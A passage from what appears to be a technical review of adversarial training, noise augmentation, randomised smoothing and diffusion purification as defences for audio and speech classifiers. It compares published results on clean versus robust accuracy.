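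The factor for ten steps is often somewhat below twelve. In a typical layer, a forward pass takes one large matrix multiplication and a backward pass takes two, one to pass the gradient to the layer below and one to compute the gradient of the layer's own weights. An attack does not need the weight gradients. If each multiplication counts as one unit of computation, an ordinary batch takes 3 units, each attack step takes 2, and the update on clean and perturbed recordings takes 6. The total is 26 units instead of 3, or nearly nine times as much computation, provided the software skips the unneeded gradients. Zhang and colleagues put typical adversarial training at more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

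Training also takes less computation if the program attacks only part of each batch. With 64 clean and 64 perturbed recordings in a batch of 128, the attack makes 640 passes over single recordings and the update makes another 128, for a total of 768, six times as many as in ordinary training. Even so, Jati and colleagues note that they could not use more than ten attack steps in training because of the computation required.

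Lipschitz regularisation needs only about three pairs per batch, but it converged so slowly that its training ran for 2,500 passes through the data, against 30 for the other methods. Over the whole of training, that is about 7,500 pairs per batch, compared with at most 360 for PGD training. Lipschitz regularisation therefore took at least twenty times as much computing as PGD training, although it failed against PGD and PGD training worked.

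All of this extra computation happens during training, so the finished classifier is no slower to use than one trained normally. For Wav2Vec2 Large, Mousavi and colleagues measured a training time of 10.7 hours per task on a single RTX 4090, a high-end desktop graphics card. That is manageable for one classifier, but the training has to be repeated for every new task on the same pretrained network, which is why their own method makes the shared network robust once, before the tasks are known.

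## What adversarial training does to accuracy on clean audio

Many papers treat lower clean accuracy as a normal consequence of adversarial training. *Towards stable AI systems for Evaluating Arabic Pronunciations* (2025), which applies PGD training to a speech classifier, calls the loss well established. *FrameShield* (2025), a paper on detecting anomalies in video, describes it as intrinsic to robust optimisation. But results in audio experiments vary, with scores on clean audio falling by as much as 29 points in one experiment and rising by 4 in another. In theory, either outcome is possible, depending on which cues a classifier uses and how far apart the classes are.

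### Why robustness may cost accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a small mathematical model in which the loss is unavoidable. It has two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input consists of one strong cue and d weak ones:

x₁ = y with probability p, otherwise −y

x₂, …, x_d₊₁ ~ N(ηy, 1)

With p = 0.95, the strong cue x₁ gives the right label 95% of the time. Each weak cue is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted by η towards the label. If there are d = 10,000 weak cues and η = 0.03, each one points to the right class only 51% of the time. But averaging them shrinks the noise to a standard deviation of 0.01 and leaves the shift at 0.03, so the average is right 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training optimises only for accuracy, so it produces a classifier that relies on the weak cues.

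An attacker who can change every value by up to 0.06 can move the mean of each weak cue from 0.03 on the correct side of zero to 0.03 on the wrong side. The average then points to the wrong class 99.9% of the time. The strong cue is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong cue is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

No classifier can have the best of both. Take an attacked input from class +1. Its strong cue is usually still +1, but its weak cues look like those of class −1. A clean input from class −1 looks exactly the same if its strong cue happens to be wrong. The classifier must give both inputs the same label, so it gets one of them wrong. Such inputs make up 95% of the attacked cases but only 5% of the clean ones, so each point of clean accuracy given up buys at most 19 points of robust accuracy:

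robust accuracy ≤ (p / (1 − p)) · (clean error)

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. More training data would not raise these limits, because they apply even to a classifier that uses the exact probabilities.

Something similar could happen in audio. Suppose each speaker in a dataset always used their own microphone. The microphone's faint hiss would be spread over thousands of spectrogram cells, which together would help identify the speaker even though each cell alone would be nearly useless. A perturbation 30 dB below the speech could easily mask or imitate the hiss. An adversarially trained recogniser would therefore have to rely more on the voice, and would lose accuracy wherever the hiss had helped.

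Tsipras and colleagues found the same pattern in simple classifiers of handwritten digits. Ordinary training gave some weight even to pixels only weakly related to the label, while adversarial training did not. Ordinary training on only the strongly related pixels also produced a robust classifier. Adding the weakly related pixels raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness.

### Why it need not

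In that model the two classes overlap, since any combination of values can occur in either. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues proved in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that the conflict disappears if the classes are far enough apart. Their proof assumes that any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, and uses a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible member.

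For a clean input, the distance to its own class is zero and the distance to every other class is at least 2r. A perturbation smaller than r changes each distance by less than r, so the distance to the right class stays below r and the distance to every other class stays above r. The classifier therefore makes no errors on clean inputs or under any perturbation smaller than r. It is also smooth, in that the distances never change faster than the input does.

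Yang and colleagues then measured the distances in four image datasets. In CIFAR-10, the closest pair of training images with different labels differed by 0.212 in at least one pixel value, nearly seven times the usual perturbation budget of 0.031. In the other three datasets, images with different labels were also more than twice the budget apart, except for a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.

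Nearly all pairs of waveforms are separated, including two recordings of the same person saying the same word. With a budget of 0.002 per sample, two one-second recordings only have to differ by 0.004 at one of their 16,000 samples. The classifier in the proof would still be of little use on real audio, because nobody can list every possible recording of a class. A version that compared new recordings with the training set would often fail, because delaying a recording by a few samples can change its distance to every other recording. The proof therefore rules out one reason for a trade-off but does not show how to train a network that avoids it.

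In their experiments, the loss came from poorer generalisation. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network labelled 99.8% of the training images correctly but only 83.5% of the test images, while an ordinary network scored 100% and 93.8%. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, recovered some of the loss. On a dataset of house numbers, it raised one TRADES network's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. An ordinary network with dropout reached 96.7% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, dropout recovered at most 1.7 points of clean accuracy, and most of the gap remained. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods, although they only reduced it in their experiments.

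Both arguments assume that test inputs come from the same source as the training inputs. The microphone hiss in the example helps only while each speaker keeps the same microphone. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) argues more generally that methods which discourage such shortcuts often lower accuracy under the training conditions, but that the shortcuts may fail when conditions change. Giving them up could therefore leave accuracy unchanged under a distribution shift, or even improve it.

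### Large losses on environmental sounds

Sallo and colleagues (2020) report the largest losses in accuracy on clean audio, in *Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers*. They trained six network designs on four types of spectrogram, using two datasets of environmental sounds. Their most accurate classifier before adversarial training was ResNet-56, a 56-layer image network. Its input combined a wavelet transform, which analyses high frequencies in shorter windows than low ones, with features describing the harmonic relations between pitches.

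Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 6.89 to 29.12 percentage points, depending on the network, spectrogram and dataset. It also meant that successful attacks needed perturbations with norms 1.37 to 2.89 times as large as before, an increase of 2.7 to 9.2 dB. This gain is modest, since an attack that had been 40 dB below the signal would still be at least 30 dB below it.

Attacks with no limit on the perturbation still succeeded more than 90% of the time by the paper's measure, which is to be expected.

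Sallo and colleagues trained only on one-step FGSM examples, and the loss function they describe leaves out the clean recordings, so it does not directly train the network to label unperturbed audio correctly. Both choices probably made the drops in clean accuracy larger. Even with clean recordings in the loss function, FGSM training lowered clean accuracy by 12 points in Jati and colleagues' experiments, compared with 2 for PGD training. The drops of 7 to 29 points are therefore poor evidence of how much multi-step training lowers clean accuracy.

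### Small losses on spoken commands

Lu and colleagues, by contrast, found that adversarial training with AutoPGD, an attack that adjusts its own step size, gave robustness "without compromising clean accuracy", though that wording could still allow for a drop of a fraction of a point. They were among the first to train audio classifiers with this attack. They also improved robustness on UrbanSound8K by combining adversarial training with CutMix, which joins pieces of two clips into a new training example.

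Guimarães, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) give more detailed figures in *VIC-KD*. They trained four networks on Speech Commands, first normally and then with TRADES. Two were large pretrained speech models and two were small enough for a cheap device. The attack combined three methods from Croce and Hein's set, with a budget of 0.0015 per sample. The table gives percentage accuracy on all 35 commands.

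| Network | Parameters | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, TRADES | Attacked, ordinary training | Attacked, TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2 | 94.4 million | 97.5 | 95.8 | 2.7 | 90.6 |
| WavLM | 94.4 million | 97.4 | 97.2 | 0.6 | 93.3 |
| XVector | 80,400 | 94.5 | 93.6 | 1.4 | 78.3 |
| TC-ResNet | 67,700 | 93.5 | 93.0 | 0.1 | 77.3 |

Clean accuracy fell by 0.2 to 1.8 points on both this task and a 12-class version of it. Robust accuracy rose by more than 75 points in every network. The large models were much more robust than the small ones, but they did not consistently lose less clean accuracy.

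Guimarães and colleagues further reduced the loss of clean accuracy by training each small network to imitate the embeddings of a large one, a form of distillation. They combined this with TRADES and added noise and reverberation. On the 12-class task, the small XVector network reached a clean accuracy of 95.9–96.5%, compared with 96.4% after ordinary training. TC-ResNet reached 95.3–95.5%, slightly above the 95.0% it reached after ordinary training. Robust accuracy was 83–86%.

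Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by between 0.1 and 1.0 points when Guimarães and colleagues compared small networks that all had a large network to imitate. Without adversarial training, these networks reached 96.6–96.9% for XVector and 95.6–96.2% for TC-ResNet. The loss does not appear in the comparison with ordinary training, where the small networks had no large network to imitate.

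### Gains on bird recordings

Heinrich and colleagues tested adversarial training where the training and test recordings differ a great deal. Their classifiers learned from BirdSet's focal recordings, usually made by pointing a microphone at one bird. The test soundscapes came from unattended microphones, which also pick up wind and insects. The figures here come from the 2026 revision of the study, which first appeared in July 2025.

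The experiments used two architectures of about 88 million parameters each. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network with an ordinary last layer. AudioProtoPNet uses the same network to compute embeddings but compares them with 20 learned prototypes per species, so a user can see which sound pattern led to a label.

Each architecture had three versions. One had ordinary training, which already included background noise, time shifts, masking and mixtures of several recordings. The second had output-space adversarial training, in which the attack raises the classification loss. The third had embedding-space training, in which the attack pushes the embedding away from its original direction and does not use the label. The embedding here is a map of 8 × 19 positions, each with a vector of 1,024 numbers, and the attack tries to increase

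D(z, z′) = average over positions h of [ 1 − max(0, cos(zₕ, z′ₕ)) ]

where z is the clean embedding and z′ the perturbed one. D is 0 if every vector keeps its direction and 1 if every vector turns by at least a right angle.

The score is the class mean average precision, which measures how well the classifier ranks clips containing a bird species above clips without it, averaged over species. A perfect score is 1. The table lists the seven test sets in order of estimated distribution shift and abbreviates ordinary training as OT, embedding-space training as ES and output-space training as OS.

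| Test set | Estimated shift | ConvNeXt OT | ConvNeXt ES | ConvNeXt OS | AudioProtoPNet OT | AudioProtoPNet ES | AudioProtoPNet OS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon basin | 10,925 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Colombia and Costa Rica | 9,368 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| NIPS4Bplus | 8,724 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Sierra Nevada | 7,974 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
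| Sapsucker Woods | 7,945 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Hawaii | 7,692 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| High Sierra Nevada | 7,621 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Mean | | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Output-space training raised the mean from 0.38 to 0.41 for ConvNeXt and to 0.42 for AudioProtoPNet. Embedding-space training helped less. The gains were smaller on a measure closer to ordinary accuracy, the share of clips in which the top-scoring species is present. Output-space training raised this share from 56% to 57% for ConvNeXt and from 54% to 57% for AudioProtoPNet, but ConvNeXt's share fell from 61% to 53% on the High Sierra Nevada recordings and from 38% to 33% on the Hawaiian ones. Heinrich and colleagues trained each version five times and kept only the run with the lowest validation loss, so their tables do not show how much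 the scores vary between runs.

#### Do the gains follow the distribution shift?

Heinrich and colleagues estimated the shift with Perch v2, a separate bird-sound network. For each species, they compared the mean and covariance of the Perch embeddings in the training and test recordings. Test sets with a larger shift tended to gain more. The rank correlation between shift and gain was 0.75 for embedding-space training and 0.43 for output-space training (1 would mean identical rankings).

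With only seven test sets, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level, and neither correlation does. Sapsucker Woods also fits the pattern badly, because it gained the most from output-space training but has only the fifth-largest shift.

An eighth set of recordings, from the Powdermill reserve in Pennsylvania, weakens the pattern further. Heinrich and colleagues left it out of the correlation because they had used it to choose the perturbation budget. Its estimated shift is fairly small (7,924), yet output-space training raised the score there by 0.09 and 0.10, more than on any test set. Including it would lower the two correlations to about 0.48 and 0.24. Choosing the best budget on these same recordings slightly inflates the gain, but even the least favourable budget gave a gain of 0.06.

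#### Input perturbations or weight perturbations?

Besides TRADES and weight perturbation, the training adds slight random noise to the weights while computing each attack. Any of these could improve generalisation. The Powdermill results suggest that the input perturbations are not the main cause:

| Training budget | Ordinary training | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
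| ConvNeXt, embedding-space | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| ConvNeXt, output-space | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| AudioProtoPNet, embedding-space | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| AudioProtoPNet, output-space | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The budgets are in standard deviations of the spectrogram values. At 0.001, even a ten-step embedding-space attack lowers the score of an ordinary classifier by only about 1%. Yet training with a one-step attack of that size gave ConvNeXt its full gain from embedding-space training. Output-space training at the same budget gave about two thirds of its largest gain. Larger input perturbations seem to help somewhat in output-space training, but most of the improvement came with perturbations almost too small to affect an ordinary classifier. Training with weight perturbation and no input perturbation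 would show how much of the gain depends on the input perturbations, but Heinrich and colleagues did not include that version.

#### Little robustness in return

These classifiers did not become very robust. Heinrich and colleagues attacked the spectrograms with ten steps of PGD and reported a robustness score:

robustness score = exp(1 − clean score / attacked score)

This measure is 1 if the attack has no effect. Otherwise, it is lower than the fraction of its clean score that the classifier keeps under attack. At a value of 0.15, for example, the classifier keeps about a third of its clean score (the clean score is 2.9 times the attacked one).

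That was the best result under output-space attacks with a budget of 0.01, and it came from AudioProtoPNet with output-space training. ConvNeXt with the same training scored 0.10. The ordinary versions scored 0.03 and 0.02, roughly a fifth of their clean performance. At budgets of 0.05 and above, every classifier scored below 0.01, even though the one-step adversarial training had used a budget of 0.1.

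Protection against embedding-space attacks was better. At a budget of 0.05, AudioProtoPNet scored 0.02 with ordinary training, 0.09 with embedding-space training and 0.56 with output-space training. Surprisingly, embedding-space training gave less protection against these attacks than output-space training did. This may be partly because of how the program computed the attacks. At the clean input, the distance D and its gradient are both zero, so a one-step attack has no direction to follow. The random noise in the weights makes the gradient non-zero, but its direction then depends largely on that noise. Such an attack is probably weak, which would also explain why the budget made so little difference to embedding-space training.

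Output-space training also made AudioProtoPNet's prototypes more stable. The test attack, with a budget of 0.1, altered recordings to make part of each one resemble a randomly chosen prototype. On a combined score for correct labels and stable embeddings, the model got 0.65 with output-space training, 0.37 with embedding-space training and 0.27 with ordinary training.

The bird experiment is therefore not a counterexample to the trade-off described by Tsipras and colleagues, because their argument concerns classifiers that are both accurate and robust, and these classifiers were not robust under output-space attacks. The experiment does provide evidence that a training method designed for robustness can improve performance on unfamiliar recordings.

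### Explaining the disagreement

| Experiment | Task | Attack used in training | Change on clean audio, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sallo and colleagues | Environmental sounds | FGSM | −29.1 to −6.9 |
| Jati and colleagues | Speakers | FGSM | −12 |
| Jati and colleagues | Speakers | PGD, 10 steps | −2 |
| Guimarães and colleagues | Spoken commands | TRADES | −1.8 to −0.2 |
| Heinrich and colleagues | Birds, under distribution shift | FGSM with TRADES and weight perturbation, output-space | +3 to +4 (mean average precision × 100) |

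The training method is the best-supported explanation for the differences in clean accuracy, because the two results of Jati and colleagues differ only in the attack used in training. Multi-step training of large speech models by Mousavi and colleagues also lowered clean accuracy by only a few points. But the bird results show that training with one-step attacks does not always lower performance on clean audio. The clean term in TRADES and the weight perturbation may have protected those classifiers, and the test recordings also differed from the training recordings.

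The choice of loss can shift the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness without removing it. In *FrameShield*'s video experiments, TRADES gave slightly better clean performance than standard adversarial training but noticeably less robustness. *Robust Alignment* (2026) is a recent attempt to reconcile the two goals.

Differences in perturbation budget explain less of the variation in clean-accuracy loss between audio studies than results on images would suggest. Tsipras and colleagues found that image classifiers lost more clean accuracy as the training budget grew. In audio, Guimarães and colleagues used a budget only 2.5 dB smaller than that of Jati and colleagues, and the losses from multi-step training were similar. Heinrich and colleagues varied their budget 200-fold and the clean score changed by no more than 0.03, though their one-step attacks may have been too weak at large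 budgets to show the real loss. Sallo and colleagues' budgets do not translate directly into changes to a waveform, so a very large budget could still partly explain their losses.

Adversarial training could raise or lower accuracy on clean audio, depending on the size of the dataset. Tsipras and colleagues found that it raised clean accuracy when training images were scarce, most clearly for handwritten digits, and lowered it when they were plentiful. The perturbed copies act as useful extra data when there are few examples. A network with many examples can reliably learn cues that small perturbations disrupt, and adversarial training lowers its accuracy by making it give up those cues.

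The audio results show the opposite pattern. Losses were under 2 points on Speech Commands, which has about 100,000 recordings, while the standard datasets of environmental sound have only 2,000 to 9,000 clips. This fits the finding of Yang and colleagues that robust networks generalise poorly from their training examples, which more data should help to correct. The gain in robustness from CutMix on UrbanSound8K is also consistent with this explanation. But Lu and colleagues reported no loss of clean accuracy on UrbanSound8K, despite its small size, so a shortage of data probably doesn't fully explain losses of up to 29 points.

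Adversarial training is more likely to look effective against a weak baseline. *Deep Spoken Keyword Spotting* (2021), a survey, describes a keyword spotter whose false alarms and missed words fell drastically after retraining on FGSM examples. The survey attributes this to the perturbed examples smoothing the network's output, which can be uneven when there is too little training data. A network with enough data or better augmentation would have less to gain.

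The bird results fit this only partly. Ordinary training already did well on NIPS4Bplus, with a score of 0.68, and adversarial training added almost nothing. But scores on the Hawaiian recordings were among the lowest, and adversarial training did not improve them either.

Distribution shift remains a plausible reason why the bird classifiers improved when most others got worse. The idea is not limited to birds, since the same survey mentions a keyword spotter for which a penalty based on adversarial examples worked better than retraining on them when the speaker was far away or the room was noisy. Testing this explanation for the bird classifiers would require scores on focal recordings held back from training, but Heinrich and colleagues report scores only for soundscapes. If adversarial training lowered the score on held-back focal recordings and raised it on soundscapes, the classifier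 had probably given up cues that work only under the training conditions. If it raised both, the more likely cause would be better regularisation, perhaps from the weight perturbation.

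## Noise as a defence, in training and at test time

Adversarial training is slow because it requires generating an attack for every batch. Adding random noise to the training recordings takes almost no computation by comparison, and many developers already add noise, echo and background chatter so that their classifiers work in noisy places. If this noise augmentation also protected against attacks, much of the extra computation would be unnecessary. A system can also add noise to each incoming recording just before classification to try to mask any perturbation.

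### Random noise in the linear case

For a classifier that decides by the sign of a weighted sum, w · x, the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues implies that an aligned perturbation of one second of audio (n = 16,000 samples) shifts the sum about √n ≈ 126 times as much as equally loud random noise. Their argument assumes weights of similar size, but the ratio is √n for any weights if the attacker is limited by l2 norm. White noise with standard deviation σ at each sample has a norm of about σ√n and typically shifts the sum by σ‖w‖₂. The attacker's best perturbation of the same norm is proportional to w and shifts the sum by σ√n · ‖w‖₂. Random noise therefore has to be about 20 · log₁₀(126) ≈ 42 dB louder than an adversarial perturbation to have the same typical effect.

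Tolerating noise gives some protection, but only against very quiet attacks. Suppose the classifier is right for 99% of noise draws at an SNR of 20 dB. Its score must then lie 2.33 standard deviations from the boundary. To cross that distance, an attacker needs only 2.33/126 of the noise's norm, which is 35 dB less. The classifier therefore resists every perturbation at an SNR above 55 dB, but one at 50 dB can fool it. Longer recordings widen the basic gap, from 42 dB to 49 dB for five seconds of audio, because √n grows.

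Neural networks are not linear, so these figures are only a guide to what experiments might find.

### Training on noisy recordings

Jati and colleagues found that adding white noise to the training recordings did not protect their speaker-identification network. Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, reached a more favourable conclusion for speech recognition. They trained four recognisers on 100 hours of LibriSpeech in three ways: with the original recordings, with speed changes of 5% in either direction, and with a combination of speed changes, background sounds and artificial echo.

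They attacked 300 recordings per recogniser with a targeted Carlini–Wagner attack of up to 3,000 steps. An attack counted as successful only if the recogniser's output exactly matched the whole sentence the attacker had chosen. The table also gives how many decibels the perturbation's peak was below the speech's peak, on average, so a lower number means that the attack needed a louder perturbation.

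| Recogniser | Success, no augmentation | Success, speed only | Success, speed, noise and echo | Level, no augmentation | Level, speed only | Level, speed, noise and echo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec | 100% | 99.6% | 100% | 35.4 dB | 29.6 dB | 35.4 dB |
| Sequence-to-sequence 1 | 88.3% | 86.0% | 74.0% | 27.2 dB | 27.5 dB | 23.9 dB |
| Sequence-to-sequence 2 | 98.3% | 99.6% | 96.0% | 42.0 dB | 41.1 dB | 37.7 dB |
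| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 56.3 dB | 54.5 dB | 54.9 dB |

Pizzi and colleagues recommend noise augmentation as a standard part of training. It does no harm here, but the benefit is small. Noise and echo forced the attacker to use a perturbation 3 to 4 dB louder on the two sequence-to-sequence recognisers and made little or no difference on the others. The largest change, 5.8 dB, came from speed changes alone on the wav2vec recogniser, and it disappeared once noise and echo were added. Differences of a few decibels may therefore be partly due to chance variation between training runs.

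The fall in attack success from 88% to 74% also overstates the protection. Even on that recogniser, transcripts differed from the attacker's sentence in only 15% of words on average, so many of the failed attacks must have nearly succeeded.

How well a recogniser tolerated ordinary noise poorly predicted its resistance to attack. Without augmentation, the wav2vec recogniser got about 5% of words wrong in noisy speech and the others about 20%, yet the attack succeeded on every wav2vec recording. The transformer and the first sequence-to-sequence recogniser coped equally badly with noise, but the attack needed a perturbation 29 dB louder on the sequence-to-sequence recogniser than on the transformer.

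The two studies may disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Pizzi and colleagues let the attack search for a quiet perturbation and measured how loud it had to be, so a gain of 4 dB shows up in their results. Jati and colleagues mostly measured accuracy at a fixed budget of about 30 dB. Their undefended network already had 0% accuracy at 40 dB, so a gain of 4 dB would leave it at 0%. The kind of noise may matter too, since white noise is less varied than real background sounds and echo.

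*Best Practices for Noise-Based Augmentation* (2021), a study of emotion recognition from speech, reports that noise augmentation can produce a false improvement in adversarial tests. Changing a recording's speed or pitch also alters the emotion that listeners hear, so the original label may no longer be right. Models trained with noise still did worse when the test contained a kind of noise missing from training.

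### Ordinary and adversarial noise at the same loudness

In *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of noise and 300 steps of PGD on 918 LibriSpeech recordings, which they fed to recognisers built on WavLM and wav2vec 2.0. One PGD attack raised the recogniser's training loss. The other pushed the last layer's representation as far as possible from its original value, without using the transcript. The table shows how many percentage points each disturbance added to WavLM's word error rate, which was 4% on clean speech.

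| SNR | Babble | Second talker | PGD on the training loss | PGD on the representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dB | 11 | 46 | 46 | 83 |
| 20 dB | 1 | 10 | 20 | 47 |
| 30 dB | 0 | 1 | 8 | 14 |
| 40 dB | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

At 20 dB, white noise added 1 point and the attack on the representation added 47 points. Babble at 10 dB did slightly less damage than this attack at 30 dB. The gap is therefore roughly 20 dB, about half of what the linear calculation gives for white noise. Babble probably does more harm than white noise of the same loudness because it resembles speech. The attacks may also have been weaker than they could be, since the one aimed at the training loss did less damage than the one that ignored the transcript.

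The white-noise results at 0 and 10 dB are not comparable with the others. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues kept the noise at a standard deviation of 0.01 and scaled it down only when it exceeded the permitted level. For speech with an amplitude of 0.06, this gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 16 dB, so the noise was never as loud as the 10 dB setting requires. The two recognisers also show the same damage, to two decimal places, from every type of ordinary noise at every level. This would be a strange coincidence for different networks, so the ordinary-noise figures for at least one of them are doubtful.

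WavLM's developers trained it partly on overlapping speech, to recover the main speaker, while wav2vec 2.0 learned from clean speech only. The extra training did not make WavLM resistant to attack. At 20 dB, the attack on the representation added 47 points to WavLM's error rate and 51 to wav2vec 2.0's, while the attack on the training loss added 20 points to WavLM's and 5 to wav2vec 2.0's. The comparison is imperfect because the WavLM recogniser learned from only 100 hours of transcribed speech and the wav2vec 2.0 recogniser from 960.

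The study also measured what happens inside the networks, using local intrinsic dimensionality. This quantity measures how quickly the number of neighbouring points grows with distance from a given point. For an embedding whose nearest neighbours lie at distances r₁ to rₖ, the estimate is

LID = − [ 1/(k − 1) · Σᵢ log(rᵢ / rₖ) ]⁻¹

where the sum runs over the first k − 1 neighbours. A high value means that most of the neighbours are almost as far away as the k-th, as happens when points spread out in many directions. At 20 dB, the attacks raised WavLM's average by 3.4 and 6.7, and ordinary noise raised it by 0.9 to 1.5. As the disturbances became quieter, the values for ordinary noise returned towards those of clean speech, but the attacks left a visible trace in the early layers. Training on ordinary noise gives a network little practice with such displacements, which may be one reason why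 it helps so little.

### Adding noise before classification

An attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation leaves the recording just across the decision boundary, so a further disturbance may easily move it back. *Robustness of Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* (Subramanian, Benetos and Sandler, 2019) tested this on five classifiers that sort everyday sounds and musical instruments into 41 classes. Four white-box attacks produced perturbations that were on average 50 to 56 dB quieter than the recordings. The table shows, in per cent, what happened to the labels after each treatment.

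| Treatment | Attacked: correct label returns | Attacked: attacker's label stays | Attacked: another wrong label | Clean: label changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White noise, 20 dB | 73.72 | 3.40 | 22.87 | 13.33 |
| White noise, 40 dB | 63.69 | 31.68 | 4.61 | 2.11 |
| White noise, 60 dB | 17.58 | 81.00 | 1.41 | 0.16 |
| Echo of a large hall | 67.07 | 4.09 | 28.83 | 17.15 |
| MP3 at 48 kbit/s | 50.23 | 45.02 | 4.75 | 6.02 |

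White noise at 20 dB undid the most attacks but changed one in eight labels on clean audio. At 40 dB, it still undid nearly two thirds of attacks and changed only 2% of labels on clean audio. Noise at 20 dB restored 98% of the labels for a network that reads mel spectrograms but 59% for another network. Subramanian and colleagues think part of the difference arose because the attacks worked on the first network's output probabilities and the second's raw scores.

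The 74% recovery rate suggests that many of these perturbations had moved recordings into small pockets of the wrong class, surrounded by the right one. If the decision boundary were flat, noise would be as likely to push a recording further across it as to push it back, and at most half of the labels would return.

However, none of the attacks were designed to handle the noise. An attacker who expects it can average the gradient over many noisy copies and look for a perturbation that works on most of them. The attacker can also use a louder perturbation, since one at 50 dB is 20 dB quieter than the common budget of 30 dB allows. These results are therefore better evidence that minimal perturbations are fragile than that the defence is strong.

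### Randomised smoothing

A system can classify many noisy copies of a recording, rather than just one, and return the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out in 2019 exactly how large a perturbation this vote can withstand. Their guarantee holds against every attack up to that size, including attacks that take the noise into account.

Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ at each sample, and the classifier gives the top label to a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half. A perturbation δ moves the centre of the noisy copies, and we need to know how far this can lower the share.

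1. The noisy copies that receive the top label form some region of the space of recordings. Its shape is unknown, but it contains a share p of the cloud.
2. Of all regions with that share, the one that loses most when the cloud moves by δ is a half-space, whose flat boundary is perpendicular to δ. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics.
3. In a half-space, only the noise along the direction of δ matters, and it is an ordinary one-dimensional Gaussian. The boundary must lie at a distance of σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from the centre, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.
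4. After the move, the distance is σ · Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂. The top label keeps its majority as long as this is positive.

The vote is therefore safe from any perturbation with

‖δ‖₂ < R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius R is 0.32. One second of speech with an amplitude of 0.06 has a norm of 0.06 × 126, or 7.6. This is 27.5 dB above R, so no perturbation more than 27.5 dB quieter than the speech can change the result. This covers the usual budget of 30 dB and the usual limit of 0.002 per sample, which allows a norm of at most 0.253.

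The difficulty is that the classifier has to be right 90% of the time in noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, which is about 12 dB louder than speech with an amplitude of 0.06. The linear calculation gives the same result, because the half-space is a linear classifier. The certified SNR is the SNR of the noise plus 42 dB, less about 2 dB for p = 0.9. Adding more noise does not necessarily increase the certified radius. If σ doubles to 0.5 and p falls to 0.7, the radius shrinks from 0.32 to 0.26.

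Wu and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each recording to certify a classifier of spoken digits. The table gives the percentage of recordings that were correctly labelled and certified up to each radius, at a noise level of 0.5. "Diffusion denoising" means that a diffusion model cleaned each noisy copy before classification.

| Method | R = 0 | R = 0.25 | R = 0.5 | R = 1.0 | R = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
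| Ordinary classifier | 30 | 21 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Classifier trained on the same noise | 49 | 39 | 33 | 14 | 3 |
| Ordinary classifier with diffusion denoising | 45 | 40 | 35 | 21 | 13 |

Noise augmentation is clearly useful here because it trains the classifier on the same noise it will meet at test time. It nearly doubled certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25. But every smoothed version labelled fewer than half of the clean test recordings correctly, while the undefended classifier labelled them all correctly. At a noise level of 1.0, the best smoothed version got 27% right.

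Developers can also use smoothing with less noise and without a certificate. Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021), in *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, combined it with a vocoder, a network that rebuilds the waveform from a spectrogram. Under adaptive attacks, speaker recognition averaged 93% accuracy, compared with 52% without a defence. The 52% average means that many of the attacks were weak, but the defence also raised accuracy by more than 90 percentage points under the Carlini–Wagner attack and under multi-step attacks allowed to change each sample by more than 0.001.

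### Purification with a diffusion model

Purification aims to keep the protective effect of noise without making the classifier listen through it. AudioPure, the purifier that Wu and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses a diffusion model trained to generate speech, but runs only the last few of its noise-removing steps:

1. It mixes the incoming waveform x with Gaussian noise z, according to x′ = √ā · x + √(1 − ā) · z. The number ā is close to 1 and falls with each additional diffusion step.
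2. The diffusion model estimates the noise in x′ and removes part of it, repeating this once for each step of noise added.
3. The system computes the mel spectrogram of the result and classifies it as usual.

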